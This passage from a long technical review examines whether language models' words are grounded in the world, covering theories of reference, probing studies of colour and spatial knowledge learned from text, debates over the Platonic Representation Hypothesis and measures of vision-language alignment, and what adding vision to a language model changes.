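| Epistemic | A word with a store of facts |

Only referential grounding connects representations to the world, since the other kinds connect them to each other. Cojocariu (2026) accepts this point in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'* but maintains that the problem remains unsolved. The point also exposes a gap in Harnad's own solution, because linking the word "horse" to a visual detector doesn't help until someone explains what makes the detector's activity about horses.

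Coelho Mollo and Millière base their explanation on theories of representation in philosophy and cognitive science. In these theories, a state represents something only if it carries information about that thing, as smoke does about fire, and a selection process favoured it for carrying that information. Smoke meets only the first condition, so it cannot be wrong about fire in the way a representation can be wrong. For example, some neurons in the visual cortex respond to edges, and evolution kept them because detecting edges was useful. When an optical illusion activates them where there is no edge, they misrepresent the scene.

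On this account, text-only models could meet both conditions. The information reaches them indirectly, through the people who wrote the text, but most people also know about enriched uranium only from others and can still talk about it. The selection comes from preference tuning, a later stage of training in which human judges compare answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. If the judges favour accuracy, training strengthens internal states that help the answers match the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest more tentatively that predicting text can be enough in narrow domains. A model trained only on the moves of the board game Othello developed an internal record of the board. When researchers altered that record, the model's predicted moves changed to match.

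Jumbly Grindrod finds it odd that a fairly minor stage of training should determine whether there is meaning. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that meaning and impressive performance are separate, and that very simple organisms can have meaningful states. A harder problem is that preference tuning directly rewards only the judges' approval, so the states it selects may have the function of tracking judges' beliefs about uranium rather than uranium itself. The Othello case avoids this problem only because the rules of the game tightly constrain the text.

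### Why a camera does not settle the matter

The vectors that a vision encoder makes from a photograph of a dog are internal codes, just like a language model's vector for the word "dog". *A Critique of Cross-modal Vector Space Alignment for Capturing Referential Semantics* (Eichholtz, 2023) discusses Anders Søgaard's proposal to make progress on grounding by matching a language model's word vectors to a vision model's object vectors. A good match would tell us something interesting about the two models, but it would still only connect vectors to other vectors.

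Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine a model trained to predict the next few seconds of recordings from brain implants, which capture everything millions of people see, hear, feel and do over their lives. The model would have as much sensorimotor grounding as anyone could want, but like a text-only model, it would be predicting records of other people's contact with the world. They concede that its records would contain far more information about that world than text does.

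Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that what training rewards matters to whether a model's words refer to things. They doubt that CLIP has referential grounding, because it is trained only to match photographs with captions. This seems too strict, since internal states that track dogs would surely help CLIP match pictures of dogs with the right captions, and Coelho Mollo and Millière allow a similar argument for predicting text. Their argument about robots is stronger. In SayCan, a language model breaks instructions into steps for a robot, but the robot's successes and failures never change the language model, so the body adds nothing to what its words refer to. Other robot models, such as RT-2, train on the actions themselves. In a later blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière wrote that in recent models of this kind, training keeps some internal states because they help the system choose actions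 that succeed.

### Getting round the problem

*A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* rejects all of these routes. It uses category theory, a branch of mathematics about objects and the arrows between them, to compare two ways of answering a question. A person can consult reliable texts and interpret them, or can prompt a model and interpret its output. In a situation h, the model is reliable if

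P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h)

Every claim a reader would take from the output is therefore one that an ideally informed person could have drawn from the texts. People also experience the world directly, which the model does not. The paper concludes that a model learns that people say "Paris is the capital of France", not that Paris *is* the capital. The people who wrote the texts grounded the words, and the model uses the results without any grounding of its own.

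The formula measures reliability, so it does not establish this. A sighted person who misremembers a fact would fail it, and a text-only model could pass. In one of the paper's examples, the support chatbot of the payments company Klarna correctly answered a programming question, but the answer counts as a failure because the company's help pages did not cover programming.

The philosophical argument therefore rests on the missing arrow for experience. The paper states that even a partial solution would require a system to develop its own causal connections to the world, perhaps by acting in a limited domain. By that standard, a robot trained without human text would count against the argument if its internal states tracked its surroundings and changed when its actions failed. But the paper also dismisses existing robots and cameras because they process representations and lack "experiential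 access". Human eyes also send signals to the brain. If a robot's causal contact with the world does not count because it lacks experience, the argument becomes one about consciousness, and the paper gives no test for that.

### What experiments can decide

*Agentic Large Language Models* reports a 2022 survey in which about half of language-technology researchers agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense. It also describes Ellie Pavlick's view that researchers should settle the question by studying models' internal representations. Doing so would resolve much of it, because experiments can show whether the relations among a model's concepts match those among the things themselves, and whether the model's answers depend on the relations among its concepts. Experiments can also test a milder version of the octopus thought experiment, by showing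 a text-trained model a few labelled coconuts and checking whether it can identify the rest.

Benchmarks and probes cannot show which theory of reference is correct. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine an untrained model whose random starting parameters happen to be identical to those of a trained one. On their theory, the trained model's states refer to things but the duplicate's do not, because the duplicate was never trained. Yet the two would get the same score on every benchmark, and a probe would find no difference between them.

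## What text alone teaches about colour and space

People choose words partly according to how things look. They write about orange flames and blue seas more often than blue flames and orange seas, so the names of similar colours tend to appear beside the same nouns. A learner with only text could infer from this pattern that red resembles orange more than blue.

Suppose that a small collection of text pairs three colour words with three nouns this often (the counts are invented):

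| | flame | flower | sea |
|---|---|---|---|
| orange | 8 | 4 | 1 |
| red | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| blue | 1 | 4 | 8 |

Each row is a vector. The cosine similarity of two rows is the sum of their column-by-column products divided by the product of their lengths. For orange and red this is (48 + 12 + 2) / (9 × 7), or 0.98. Red and blue score 0.54, and orange and blue 0.40, so the three pairs rank as most people would rank them by eye. But word statistics reflect appearance only to the extent that people use the words to describe it. If the collection also mentions the Red Sea six times, red's similarity to blue rises to 0.87 and its similarity to orange falls to 0.72.

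Text also carries information about space, because writers often mention neighbouring places together. *Spatial Representations Without Spatial Computations* (Gatti et al., 2022) cites evidence that word co-occurrence alone is enough to recover some properties of geographical maps.

### Colour terms and perceived colour

In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) looked for this structure in real models. They used CIELAB, a colour space with one coordinate for lightness, one for red against green and one for blue against yellow. The distance between two colours in this space corresponds to how different they look. In an earlier study, 51 people had named each of 330 colour samples, so the team placed each of 18 common colour terms at the average position of the samples given that name. They then took vectors for the same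 terms from BERT, a text-only model that learns by filling in hidden words, and from two similar models.

One test ranked every pair of terms by similarity in each space and checked whether the two rankings agreed. The measure, Kendall's τ, is the share of comparisons on which the rankings agree minus the share on which they disagree. BERT's best layer scored 0.24 when the terms appeared in simple, uniform sentences, which means the rankings agreed on about 62% of comparisons, compared with 50% by chance. The match is real but loose, and it hardly depends on a sophisticated model. Older word vectors that ignore context scored 0.23, and plain co-occurrence statistics scored between 0.11 and 0.17.

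A second test trained a linear map to predict a sample's position in the CIELAB colour space from the vectors of the words people used for it. For BERT, the map explained 76 percentage points more of the variation than a map trained on shuffled colours. This test is easier to pass than the first because the map can use only the parts of the vector that concern colour. Thirty to forty of the vector's dimensions predicted the position nearly as well as all of them.

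Colour terms that modify many different nouns matched perception better than terms that occur in fixed phrases, such as "Red Army", "Black Death" and, in the earlier example, "Red Sea". Warm colours also matched perception better than cool ones, perhaps because they more often belong to objects people want to talk about, while blues and greens more often belong to the background.

### Matching words to pictures

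Colour is an unusually tidy domain, but *Probing Contextual Language Models for Common Ground with Visual Representations* (Ilharco, Zellers and colleagues, 2020) had already looked at everyday objects. The researchers took nouns from image captions and trained a probe to turn BERT's vector for each noun into the vector that an object detector, a separate vision network, gave to the matching patch of the photograph. They kept BERT and the detector fixed, then tested the probe on 200 kinds of object that had not appeared in its training.

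The probe's first choice showed the right kind of object 88% of the time, compared with 6% for random choice. The exact patch was among its top five choices 36% of the time. Word vectors that ignore context did about as well on the kind of object (87%) but only about half as well on the exact patch (18.5%), since they cannot distinguish a sleeping dog from a running one. In a smaller test with 100 patches, the probe picked the exact patch 43% of the time using BERT's vectors, and people picked it 76% of the time.

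The high score for kinds of object is somewhat less impressive than it looks. The detector had learned from photographs that people had labelled, including ones of the 200 held-out kinds, so language had already influenced how it grouped objects. The probe also needed many paired examples to translate between the two sets of vectors.

### Learning directions from a few labels

In a stricter test, a text-trained model sees a few labelled examples and must label new ones. Patel and Pavlick (2022), in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, tested GPT-2 and GPT-3 on typed grids of zeros containing a single 1. Each grid's label gave the position of the 1, for example "right" or "northeast". After 20 labelled grids, GPT-3 gave the correct spatial term for a new grid 45% of the time, compared with 16% for guessing among the six terms. The GPT-2 models did no better than guessing.

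In a harder version, the examples covered only some directions, such as north and east, and the test asked for others, such as south and west. GPT-3 scored 30%, compared with 13% for guessing among the eight directions. It scored 23% on a similar task with colours written as red, green and blue values. (The paper's prose gives a figure above 40%, which its results table does not support.) The colour scoring was lenient, since "red" counted as correct for "deep tuscan red", but many wrong answers were close, such as "wine" for dark red.

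Web pages contain plenty of colour codes and grids of numbers, so GPT-3 might have remembered the usual labels. Patel and Pavlick tested this by rotating all the labels together, so that if east was called north, west was called south. This kept the relations between the words. GPT-3 did almost as well with rotated directions (29%) as with the true ones, but fell to 8% when the labels were shuffled at random. This is good evidence that it used relations among direction words that it had learned from text. The exact scores matter less, because GPT-3 dates from 2020.

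### Drawing through code

Text-only models can't produce pictures directly, but they can write programs that draw. In *A Vision Check-up for Language Models*, Sharma, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for code that would draw shapes, objects and whole scenes. The version of GPT-4 they used accepts only text, but it may still have been trained on images. The models could arrange several objects sensibly and combine unrelated ideas, as in a car-shaped birthday cake. They did badly on texture, precise shapes and the points where objects touch, and they couldn't reliably draw digits.

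The models were much worse at recognising drawings than at producing them. People drew objects and scenes in an interface that recorded their strokes as code, and the models had to pick the right description from five. GPT-4 scored 23% on objects and 21% on scenes, where chance was 20%. GPT-3.5 scored 38% on scenes but only 23% on objects. The models failed most often on drawings that departed from the stereotype, which suggests that some of their skill at drawing came from standard ways of depicting things rather than from working out what a set of lines would look like.

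Still, the pictures contained visual information. Sharma and colleagues trained a vision network on 1.3 million images made by blending 80,000 of them, then tested how well its features could sort real photographs into a thousand categories. It reached 36% accuracy, compared with 4% for an untrained network and 56% for one trained on real photographs. The researchers attributed much of the shortfall to missing texture.

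Newer text-only models also have trouble with exact geometry. *A failure of Imagination* tested text-only versions of Qwen 2.5 and Mistral on code that drew rectangles and trapeziums, with the edges listed in random order. The models could often work out which edges formed a closed shape, but they also had to judge angles to tell rectangles from trapeziums. They scored far below the vision-trained versions of the same models when those versions were shown the finished picture.

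### What writers leave out

These failures have at least two causes. One is reporting bias, the tendency of writers to leave out what readers will assume. Someone writing about a banana has little reason to say that it is yellow but might well say that it is green, so text misrepresents how common each colour is. Abdou and colleagues describe a 2020 study in which Vered Shwartz and Yejin Choi hid colour words in Wikipedia sentences and had models fill them in. The models could link objects to their colours to some extent but tended to overgeneralise. Abdou and colleagues also describe a 2017 study by Li Lucy and Jon Gauthier, which found that word vectors captured perceptual features less well than encyclopedic facts and categories.

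The other cause is that words are coarse. "Rough" describes the surfaces of bark, brick and unshaven skin, and a written description rarely specifies the exact outline of a leaf. More text of the same kind would not help much, because it would leave out the same detail. Text conveys relations far better, because thousands of sentences depend on north being opposite south, or on wheels being parts of bicycles, even if none states it.

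People also seem able to learn about colour from language. Abdou and colleagues cite two studies in which people born blind showed a striking understanding of which colours are alike and what colours objects have, although the blind participants described earlier disagreed with sighted people about the colours of animals.

### Which texts prepare a model to see

In *Learning to See Before Seeing*, Han, Tong and colleagues (2025) found it only partly true that more descriptions of visible things help a text model that later receives images. More descriptions should help if they are the main source of visual knowledge. The researchers trained 16 text models, each on 30 billion tokens from a single source such as code, literature or writing about food. They then attached the same vision encoder to every model and gave them all the same training on images, so differences in how well the models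 answered questions about pictures came from the text.

On tests of counting, spatial relations and visual puzzles, the best models included those trained on writing about art and food, but also those trained on code, mathematics and academic papers, even though less than 4% of the code described anything visible. When the researchers varied the mix of training text, a small amount of visual description improved scores, and more added little. Scores kept rising with the share of text that involves reasoning until it reached about 75% of the total.

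The best of about two dozen mixtures contained roughly 60% reasoning text and 15% visual text. It averaged 32.7% across the picture tests, while the others ranged from 30.7% to 32.6%, so the results are weak evidence for those exact proportions. A larger comparison, of 7-billion-parameter models trained on a trillion tokens each, supported the general idea. A mixture with more reasoning text scored 38.64%, compared with 37.32% for one chosen to suit language tasks. The model trained on more reasoning text was also better at predicting text, so part of its advantage may come from being a better language model overall.

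Han and colleagues conclude that text teaches models two separate abilities, reasoning and perception. Reasoning learned from text carries over to pictures whichever vision encoder the model uses. Perception, such as noticing a small object or reading a label, depends more on the encoder and on later training with images. Only a broad sample of web text clearly helped perception. A high score on questions about pictures is therefore weak evidence that a model learned from text how things look, since it may instead have learned to reason about the encoder's output.

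*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026), a follow-up from Meta and Oxford, kept the amount of image data fixed and increased the text from zero to 200 billion tokens. Scores improved in every category of question about images, though the models given more text also had more training in total.

### Knowledge that a model does not use

*Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) reviews many findings of spatial structure in models' activations, including evidence that large language models encode places and dates linearly. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could use a layout they had just inferred.

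They assigned unrelated words to the squares of a hidden grid, 4 by 4 or 5 by 5, and gave the model a long list of the words visited on a random walk from square to neighbouring square. Nothing in the prompt mentioned a grid. To see whether the model had found one, they measured

E = (sum of ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² over neighbouring words) / (sum of ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² over all pairs)

where hᵢ is the average hidden state for word i. A low value means that neighbours on the grid have similar vectors. As the walk went on, E generally fell, so the activations came to reflect the layout.

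The four open models in the study could usually continue the walk with a valid neighbour when the walk was part of their own reply. They often failed when it was in the user's message, which put a few formatting tokens between the walk and the answer, even though their activations reflected the layout just as well.

They also struggled to apply the layout to a new task. The prompt added examples that paired each word with, say, the word two squares below it, and the models then had to name the partner of a new word. Accuracy was about 40% on the smaller grid and lower on the larger one. When the prompt gave the coordinates of every word, some models passed 75% on the smaller grid, so the rule was not the main obstacle. The words' hidden states also reflected the grid less faithfully in the examples than during the walk.

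Lack of visual training cannot be the whole explanation, because three of the four models were versions of Gemma 3, which also accepts images. Lepori and colleagues also tested GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, 2025 models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. They did much better when the words lay along a hidden line, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. When the coordinates were written out, the Gemini models made almost no mistakes.

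The hidden layout has some influence on what a model predicts. In *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (2026), each square of a hidden grid could produce any of four words, and the researchers made sure that certain pairs of words from neighbouring squares never appeared one after the other in the walk. When one word of such a pair came up, the model still favoured the other over words from non-neighbouring squares. So it had learned more than which words follow which, and it used the layout to predict the next step. The models in Lepori and colleagues' study could also do this, at least while continuing a walk, but they mostly could not use the same layout to answer a different question.

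## Whether separately trained vision and language models converge

If a language model can learn from writing that red resembles orange, a vision model might learn the same thing from photographs. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that neural networks trained on different kinds of data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, and that they get closer to it as they become larger and more capable. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of things. In this analogy, text and photographs are different shadows of the same world.

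If the hypothesis is true, the choice between training on text and training on images matters little. Huh and colleagues infer that sentences should help train a vision model and photographs should help train a language model, with some ratio between the value of a pixel and that of a word. They also infer that language models would achieve "some notion of grounding in the visual domain" even without images paired with text. The main benefit of such pairs might be that a model needs fewer examples, in which case training on images would speed up learning without changing what the model eventually learns.

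Their theoretical argument concerns an idealised world made up of separate events, each of which produces exactly one image and one caption. A model learns which observations tend to occur close together. It adjusts its vectors until the similarity of two observations a and b equals, apart from a constant,

K(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))]

where P(a, b) is the probability that the two occur near each other, and P(a) and P(b) are their separate probabilities. Because images and captions match one to one, these probabilities are the same for both, so a vision model and a language model should arrive at the same table of similarities. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that real images and captions do not match in this way. It is hard to see how a picture could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech", or how words could convey everything about watching a solar eclipse.

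### Counting shared neighbours

Nobody can compare a vision model's vectors with a language model's directly, because they have different lengths and their numbers stand for different things. Researchers instead compare which items each model treats as similar, which they call representational alignment. The measure that Huh and colleagues chose starts from n photographs with captions. For each pair i, Vᵢ is the set of the k other photographs that the vision model places closest to photograph i, and Tᵢ is the set of the k other captions that the language model places closest to caption i. The score is the average share of neighbours that the two sets have in common:

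m = (1/n) Σ |Vᵢ ∩ Tᵢ| / k

Here is an invented example with five pairs and k = 2:

| Pair | Closest photographs | Closest captions | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat on a sofa | dog, lion | dog, lion | 2 |
| Dog on a sofa | cat, lion | cat, lion | 2 |
| Lion in dry grass | wheat field, cat | cat, dog | 1 |
| Wheat field | tractor, lion | tractor, lion | 2 |
| Tractor in a field | wheat field, lion | wheat field, dog | 1 |

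The models share 8 neighbours out of 10, so the score is 0.8, but choosing neighbours at random would give an average of k/(n − 1), or 0.5. Some of the agreement also comes from the small size of the collection. For example, both models count the lion as a neighbour of the wheat field only because nothing else is closer.

Huh and colleagues used k = 10 and 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia, for which the chance score is about 0.01. Language models that were better at predicting text agreed more with vision models, but the highest score was only 0.16, or fewer than two shared neighbours in ten. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference. A text-only model can score low and still contain the visual information that probes find, because the score is calculated from the whole vector, not just the part that holds that information.

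### Width and depth

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that larger models can seem more alike just because they are larger. One cause is width, the number of values in each vector, which affects measures that compare the similarities between all pairs of samples. One such measure is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which runs from 0 to 1. For unrelated data, its chance level grows roughly with d/n, the width divided by the number of samples. The chance level of the nearest-neighbour score is k/(n − 1), where k is the number of neighbours compared, so it does not depend on width.

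The other cause is model depth. Researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. A vision model with 24 layers and a language model with 32 give 768 comparisons, any of which could score high by chance, and deeper models give more.

To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the captions so that each goes with a random image, then repeat the whole calculation, including the search for the best pair of layers. After many shuffles, they find the threshold τ that only 5% of the shuffled scores exceed. A real score s becomes (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if it is below the threshold. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, this correction lowered the correlation between CKA alignment and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for the nearest-neighbour measure stayed near 0.85. They conclude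 that as models improve, their representations become more similar in which items are neighbours, but not in how far apart items are.

*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) gives another reason to distrust raw CKA scores. Language models with random parameters scored 0.864 for similarity to one another, while trained models scored 0.612. Much of a high score can therefore come from shared architecture rather than training.

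### A car among millions of photographs

The nearest-neighbour measure has its own weakness, because its result depends on the size of the collection. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a photograph of a car. In a small collection, the nearest neighbour is likely to be some other car for both models. In a large one, the vision model finds a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption that names the same model of car, whatever its pose, so the two choices do not match even though both are reasonable.

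Koepke and colleagues tested this by enlarging the collection from 1,024 pairs to 15 million. The score for the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA fell from 0.135 to 0.008 with ten neighbours, and from 0.058 to 0.001 with one. As the collection grew to a million, the one-neighbour score between two sizes of OpenLLaMA stayed at about 0.6, and the score between two sizes of DINOv2 stayed between 0.35 and 0.45, so enlarging the collection does not always lower the score. When the researchers kept the neighbourhood at 1% of the growing collection, agreement between vision and language also held steady. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 is about 1%, so the original test had measured agreement only at this coarse level.

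A score of 0.008 among 15 million pairs is still thousands of times higher than chance. Koepke and colleagues reply that identical representations would agree at every level of detail. This is a fair objection to the claim that models converge on a *single* representation, but it does not refute the coarse agreement between them.

They also tested whether poor captions explained the decline. Replacing the Wikipedia captions with machine-written descriptions of about 500 words raised the scores, but they still fell as the collection grew. Another test exposed a flaw in the ten-neighbour score. As the number of images per caption increased from 1 to 12, the score dropped from 0.119 to 0.012, while CKA hardly moved. The vision model was finding other images with the same caption, and the score counted these as disagreements.

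Measures that use all the distances suggest that the models share a few broad distinctions. Koepke and colleagues tested this on photographs from ImageNet, a collection sorted into a thousand categories. When they kept only the three strongest directions of variation in each model's vectors, the two models' orderings of distances had a correlation of 0.75. Restoring the other directions lowered the correlation to 0.55 but barely changed the agreement between two vision models.

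One result fits less well with their conclusion that the models agree on categories and differ on details. Within single categories, agreement between vision and language models was 77–85% of the agreement between vision models, compared with 51–58% for the ordering of all the images. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) also reports that vision and language models share subtle distinctions that match human judgements. It may therefore be too simple to describe what the models share as coarse.

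### Do better language models still agree more with vision models?

Koepke and colleagues also checked whether newer language models continue the original trend. They fitted a line to the models that Huh and colleagues had used, then tested whether it predicted the alignment of newer ones. On four benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, the line did worse than guessing the newer models' average alignment, because alignment had levelled off. The trend partly continued on two benchmarks closer to ordinary text prediction.

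In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) found that the trend does persist when the captions are good. They compared 21 language models with DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, using 1,024 pairs and ten neighbours. These are the correlations between a language model's alignment and its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge:

| Captions | Correlation |
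|---|---|
| Short and machine-written (CC3M) | 0.26 |
| Short and noisy, from Wikipedia (WIT) | 0.46 |
| Long and written by people (DOCCI) | 0.66 |
| The same DOCCI captions, cut to about a tenth of their length | 0.59 |

The last row suggests that length is not the main reason for the difference. Caption quality may be the main reason, but the datasets also contain different images. The benchmark matters too. With the DOCCI captions, alignment correlated with scores on science questions (0.73) but not significantly with scores on school mathematics.

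The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Both find a weak trend on Wikipedia captions. Their tests also differ, since Herbst and colleagues calculate one correlation across older and newer models, while Koepke and colleagues test whether older models predict newer ones. If alignment rises at first and then levels off, both results can be correct. Herbst and colleagues also did not test fine detail, because ten neighbours among 1,024 pairs is again about 1%. In the million-pair collection, Koepke and colleagues saw the trend disappear with ten neighbours and return with 1%. Good captions may therefore restore the trend, but only for coarse agreement.

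Herbst and colleagues also provide baselines for interpreting these scores. With DOCCI captions, the best pairs of separately trained vision and language models scored just above 0.3, while two vision models or two language models scored about 0.5. CLIP, which learned to match images with captions, scored only 0.29, but a newer model trained on both images and text reached 0.445. A score of 0.3 is therefore substantial, though well below the score for two models of the same kind.

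### Whether the mismatch is in the data

Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026) argue in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* that larger models will not close the gap between vision and language, because images and text contain different information and a larger model still cannot recover what a caption leaves out. They found two photographs of small birds whose captions had a cosine similarity of 0.97, while the photographs had a similarity of −0.06. Two city scenes showed the reverse, with similar photographs (0.96) and different captions (0.44).

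They also prove a condition for translating perfectly between models by a linear map, which multiplies and adds the numbers in a vector. Such a map from a vision model to a language model exists only if every relation such as

v(zebra) = v(horse) + v(stripes)

that holds among the vision model's vectors also holds among the language model's. To test this, they collected images for 15,455 analogies, such as "Paris is to France as London is to the UK". Text models placed the right answer among their top ten choices more than 75% of the time, and vision models less than 45%. This shows that the models contain different relations, although photographs could hardly be expected to reveal which city is the capital of which country.

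Their comparison of similarity values is weaker evidence. They found that vision and text models differed about three times as much as two text models did. But the two text models were versions of the same system, and by the same measure DINOv3 differed more from CLIP's vision encoder than from a text model. The measure compares raw cosine values, so it counts models as different when they use different parts of the scale, even if they rank the items alike.

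Gideoni and colleagues ran a more convincing, practical test. They connected an image classifier to a language model and trained them on images with text, leaving out certain concepts, such as pizza and umbrella, that both had already learned. If the two models had organised their concepts in nearly the same way, the connection should have worked for the missing concepts too. The combined model named those concepts in 21.5% of test photographs, compared with 87.3% when the training included them, so some knowledge carried over but most did not.

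Gideoni and colleagues conclude that a strong version of the hypothesis is false but accept that partial alignment probably exists. Koepke and colleagues give a different reason for the gap. In their ImageNet tests, longer descriptions stopped improving agreement after 100 to 250 words, so they argue that the models organise the same information differently. Missing information could still contribute, since even 500 words omit much of what a photograph shows. The two explanations are compatible, and both count against full convergence.

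### Moving a word from one model to another

The strongest recent evidence for the hypothesis comes from an experiment that changed what a model reported seeing. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, Murphy and Brostow (2026) calculated, for each word, the direction in a model's hidden states that most increases its tendency to produce that word. They then used 1,446 words, which did not include "elephant" or "dog", to find a rotation that aligns one model's directions with another's while keeping the angles between them.

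Researchers gave Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model, a picture of a dog. They took the text-only Llama 3.1's vector for "elephant", subtracted its vector for "dog", rotated the result, and added it to the image patches in Qwen3-VL, which then identified the animal as an elephant. When they altered only one half of a picture containing two dogs, the model named the new object only in that half. This worked in 92% of tests across a range of objects and four language models, three of them text-only. The relations that a model learns from text can therefore control how another model interprets an image.

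Qwen3-VL was trained on text as well as images, which might explain the match. Murphy and Brostow therefore repeated the test on 19 image classifiers trained without text. A rotated word vector still pushed a classifier towards the right category, but only 23% as strongly as the classifier's own vector did. About two-thirds of the push also went to related categories. People had chosen the categories and labelled the training images, so human concepts had shaped the classifiers. DINOv2 and DINOv3, which were trained without labels, showed no alignment of this kind, although their activations do resemble those of language models. Labels may therefore explain part of the match.

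### Asking a text-only model to imagine seeing

A language model's alignment with vision also depends on what it is asked to do. In *Words That Make Language Models Perceive*, Wang, Isola and Cheung (2025) gave captions to text-only Qwen3 models and asked them to imagine seeing or hearing what the captions described. The models each wrote a continuation, usually of 128 tokens, and the researchers averaged the hidden states over it. They compared these averages with DINOv2's vectors for the matching images and with vectors for matching recordings from BEATs, a model trained on sound.

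Asking the largest model to imagine seeing moved its representations towards the vision model's and away from the sound model's, while asking it to imagine hearing did the opposite. For example, one caption described *nasi goreng Pattaya*, fried rice in an omelette. Without a request to imagine seeing the dish, the model wrote about where people eat it, and the caption's nearest neighbours included a species of lizard and a cultural centre in South Korea. With the request, the model described the rice, omelette and toppings, and the neighbours became other dishes.

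The effect came from the text that the model wrote. When the researchers measured the hidden states before the model had written anything, the request to imagine seeing lowered alignment. Rewriting the continuations without sensory words also lowered alignment, and so did adding random visual words to the captions, so the descriptions had to suit the scene. In the prompt, "describe" could work better than "imagine". The simplest explanation, which doesn't require anything like a mental image, is that the model used what it had learned from text to write a more detailed caption. Huh and colleagues had already found that more detailed captions improve alignment.

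Asking a model to imagine seeing a picture had a small practical benefit. When Qwen3-14B answered questions about pictures from captions alone, the request raised its overall score from 64.78 to 67.14. The request could also mislead a model. Given the caption "MOLA map of Suess", which refers to a map of Mars, one model started to speculate about Dr. Seuss.

### What similar geometry shows about grounding

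None of these measures can show that a language model's words refer to things, because even a perfect score would only connect vectors to other vectors. Researchers also have to specify which caption belongs to which image.

Similar geometry could still make grounding easier to acquire. Huh and colleagues draw a comparison with William Molyneux's 1688 question of whether a person born blind who gained sight could recognise shapes by sight alone. They predict that the person could not at first but would soon learn to match what they saw with what they had felt, and they cite evidence that children who gain sight learn this quickly. Similarly, if a language model's concepts had nearly the same structure as a vision model's, a few labelled images might be enough to match the remaining concepts. The missing-concept test suggests that current models are not yet similar enough in structure for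 this to work reliably.

Models can also form similar representations of their inputs but use them differently. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, language models with similar representations disagreed in their reasoning, and the similarity was greatest on hard problems, where reasoning failed. Similar representations are therefore weak evidence about what a model can do.

The differences between vision and language models matter more than their similarities to the claim that visual training adds something to language models. Vision models contain distinctions, such as a car's pose, that text-only models organise differently or lack, so images could teach a language model something new. Comparing the geometry of separately trained models cannot show whether the language model would use that knowledge when given only text.

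## Adding vision to a trained language model

Late fusion gives a trained language model access to visual distinctions it may lack. Researchers can compare the model before and after late fusion to test whether the training also changes how it handles text without an image.

### One training step

Suppose that a training example consists of a photograph of a red ball, the question "What colour is the ball?" and the answer "red". The vision encoder and the projection layer, or connector, turn the photograph into vectors that join the question's word embeddings in one sequence. The loss on the answer is

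L = −Σ log p(aᵢ | v₁, …, vₘ, q, a₁, …, aᵢ₋₁)

where v₁ to vₘ are the image vectors, q is the question and aᵢ is the answer's token at position i. If the model gives "red" a probability of 0.25, the loss is 1.39. Training adjusts the parameters to make "red" more likely, and at a probability of 0.5 the loss would be 0.69. In Qwen2.5-VL, as *A failure of Imagination* describes it, these adjustments reach the encoder, the connector and the language model.

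A model that ignored the photograph could only guess a common colour for balls, so the loss rewards using the image vectors. But the loss has no term for what the model does with the word "ball" when there is no picture. The language model uses the same parameters with and without images, so its handling of text may change as a side effect, but nothing in the loss pushes that change towards anything visual. Training often includes some plain text too, as in the last stage of Qwen2-VL, which rewards the model for continuing to handle text well. Some developers freeze the language model while adding vision, so its answers to plain text cannot change. *Seeing Helps Reasoning in Language Models* (Gan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes this as common practice, adopted because images often make the model worse at text.

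A model can also get better at using images without getting better at text. In *Focusing Where Vision Matters* (2026), extra training improved visual grounding in two vision-language models but left their text scores largely unchanged. For example, LLaVA-1.5 13B scored 51.68% on MMLU before the training and 51.35% after it.

### Early comparisons

In *Does Vision-and-Language Pretraining Improve Lexical Grounding?*, Yun, Sun and Pavlick (2021) compared two early vision-language models, VideoBERT and VisualBERT, with text-only versions of each. VideoBERT was trained on about 300,000 cooking videos and their transcribed speech, and VisualBERT on captioned photographs. VisualBERT started from BERT's trained parameters, as in late fusion, while this version of VideoBERT started from scratch. The text-only versions were trained on the same transcripts or captions, so a difference in wording could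 not explain any gain.

In one test, Yun and colleagues trained three kinds of classifier on each model's vectors to choose which of two methods would achieve a physical goal, such as using steel wool or cotton balls to remove gloss from furniture. Visual input changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +3.0 points. Text alone made a similar difference, as the version of VideoBERT trained only on the transcripts beat the original BERT by 1.0 to 2.4 points. On tests of sentence structure, such as whether the vectors show that "apples" and "them" refer to the same things, visual input added about half a point at most.

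Another test used probes to predict the adjective describing a noun, such as "sharp" for "knife", from the noun's vector. The probes were right at least 98% of the time for both models and both twins, which left almost no room for vision to help. The adjective was also in the same sentence as the noun, so a probe could succeed even if the model encoded nothing about what a sharp knife looks like.

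Yun and colleagues judged the gains too small to show a general benefit, but did not conclude that grounding is unimportant. They also warned that cooking videos and captions differ from the text in most of their tests.

### Questions about the senses

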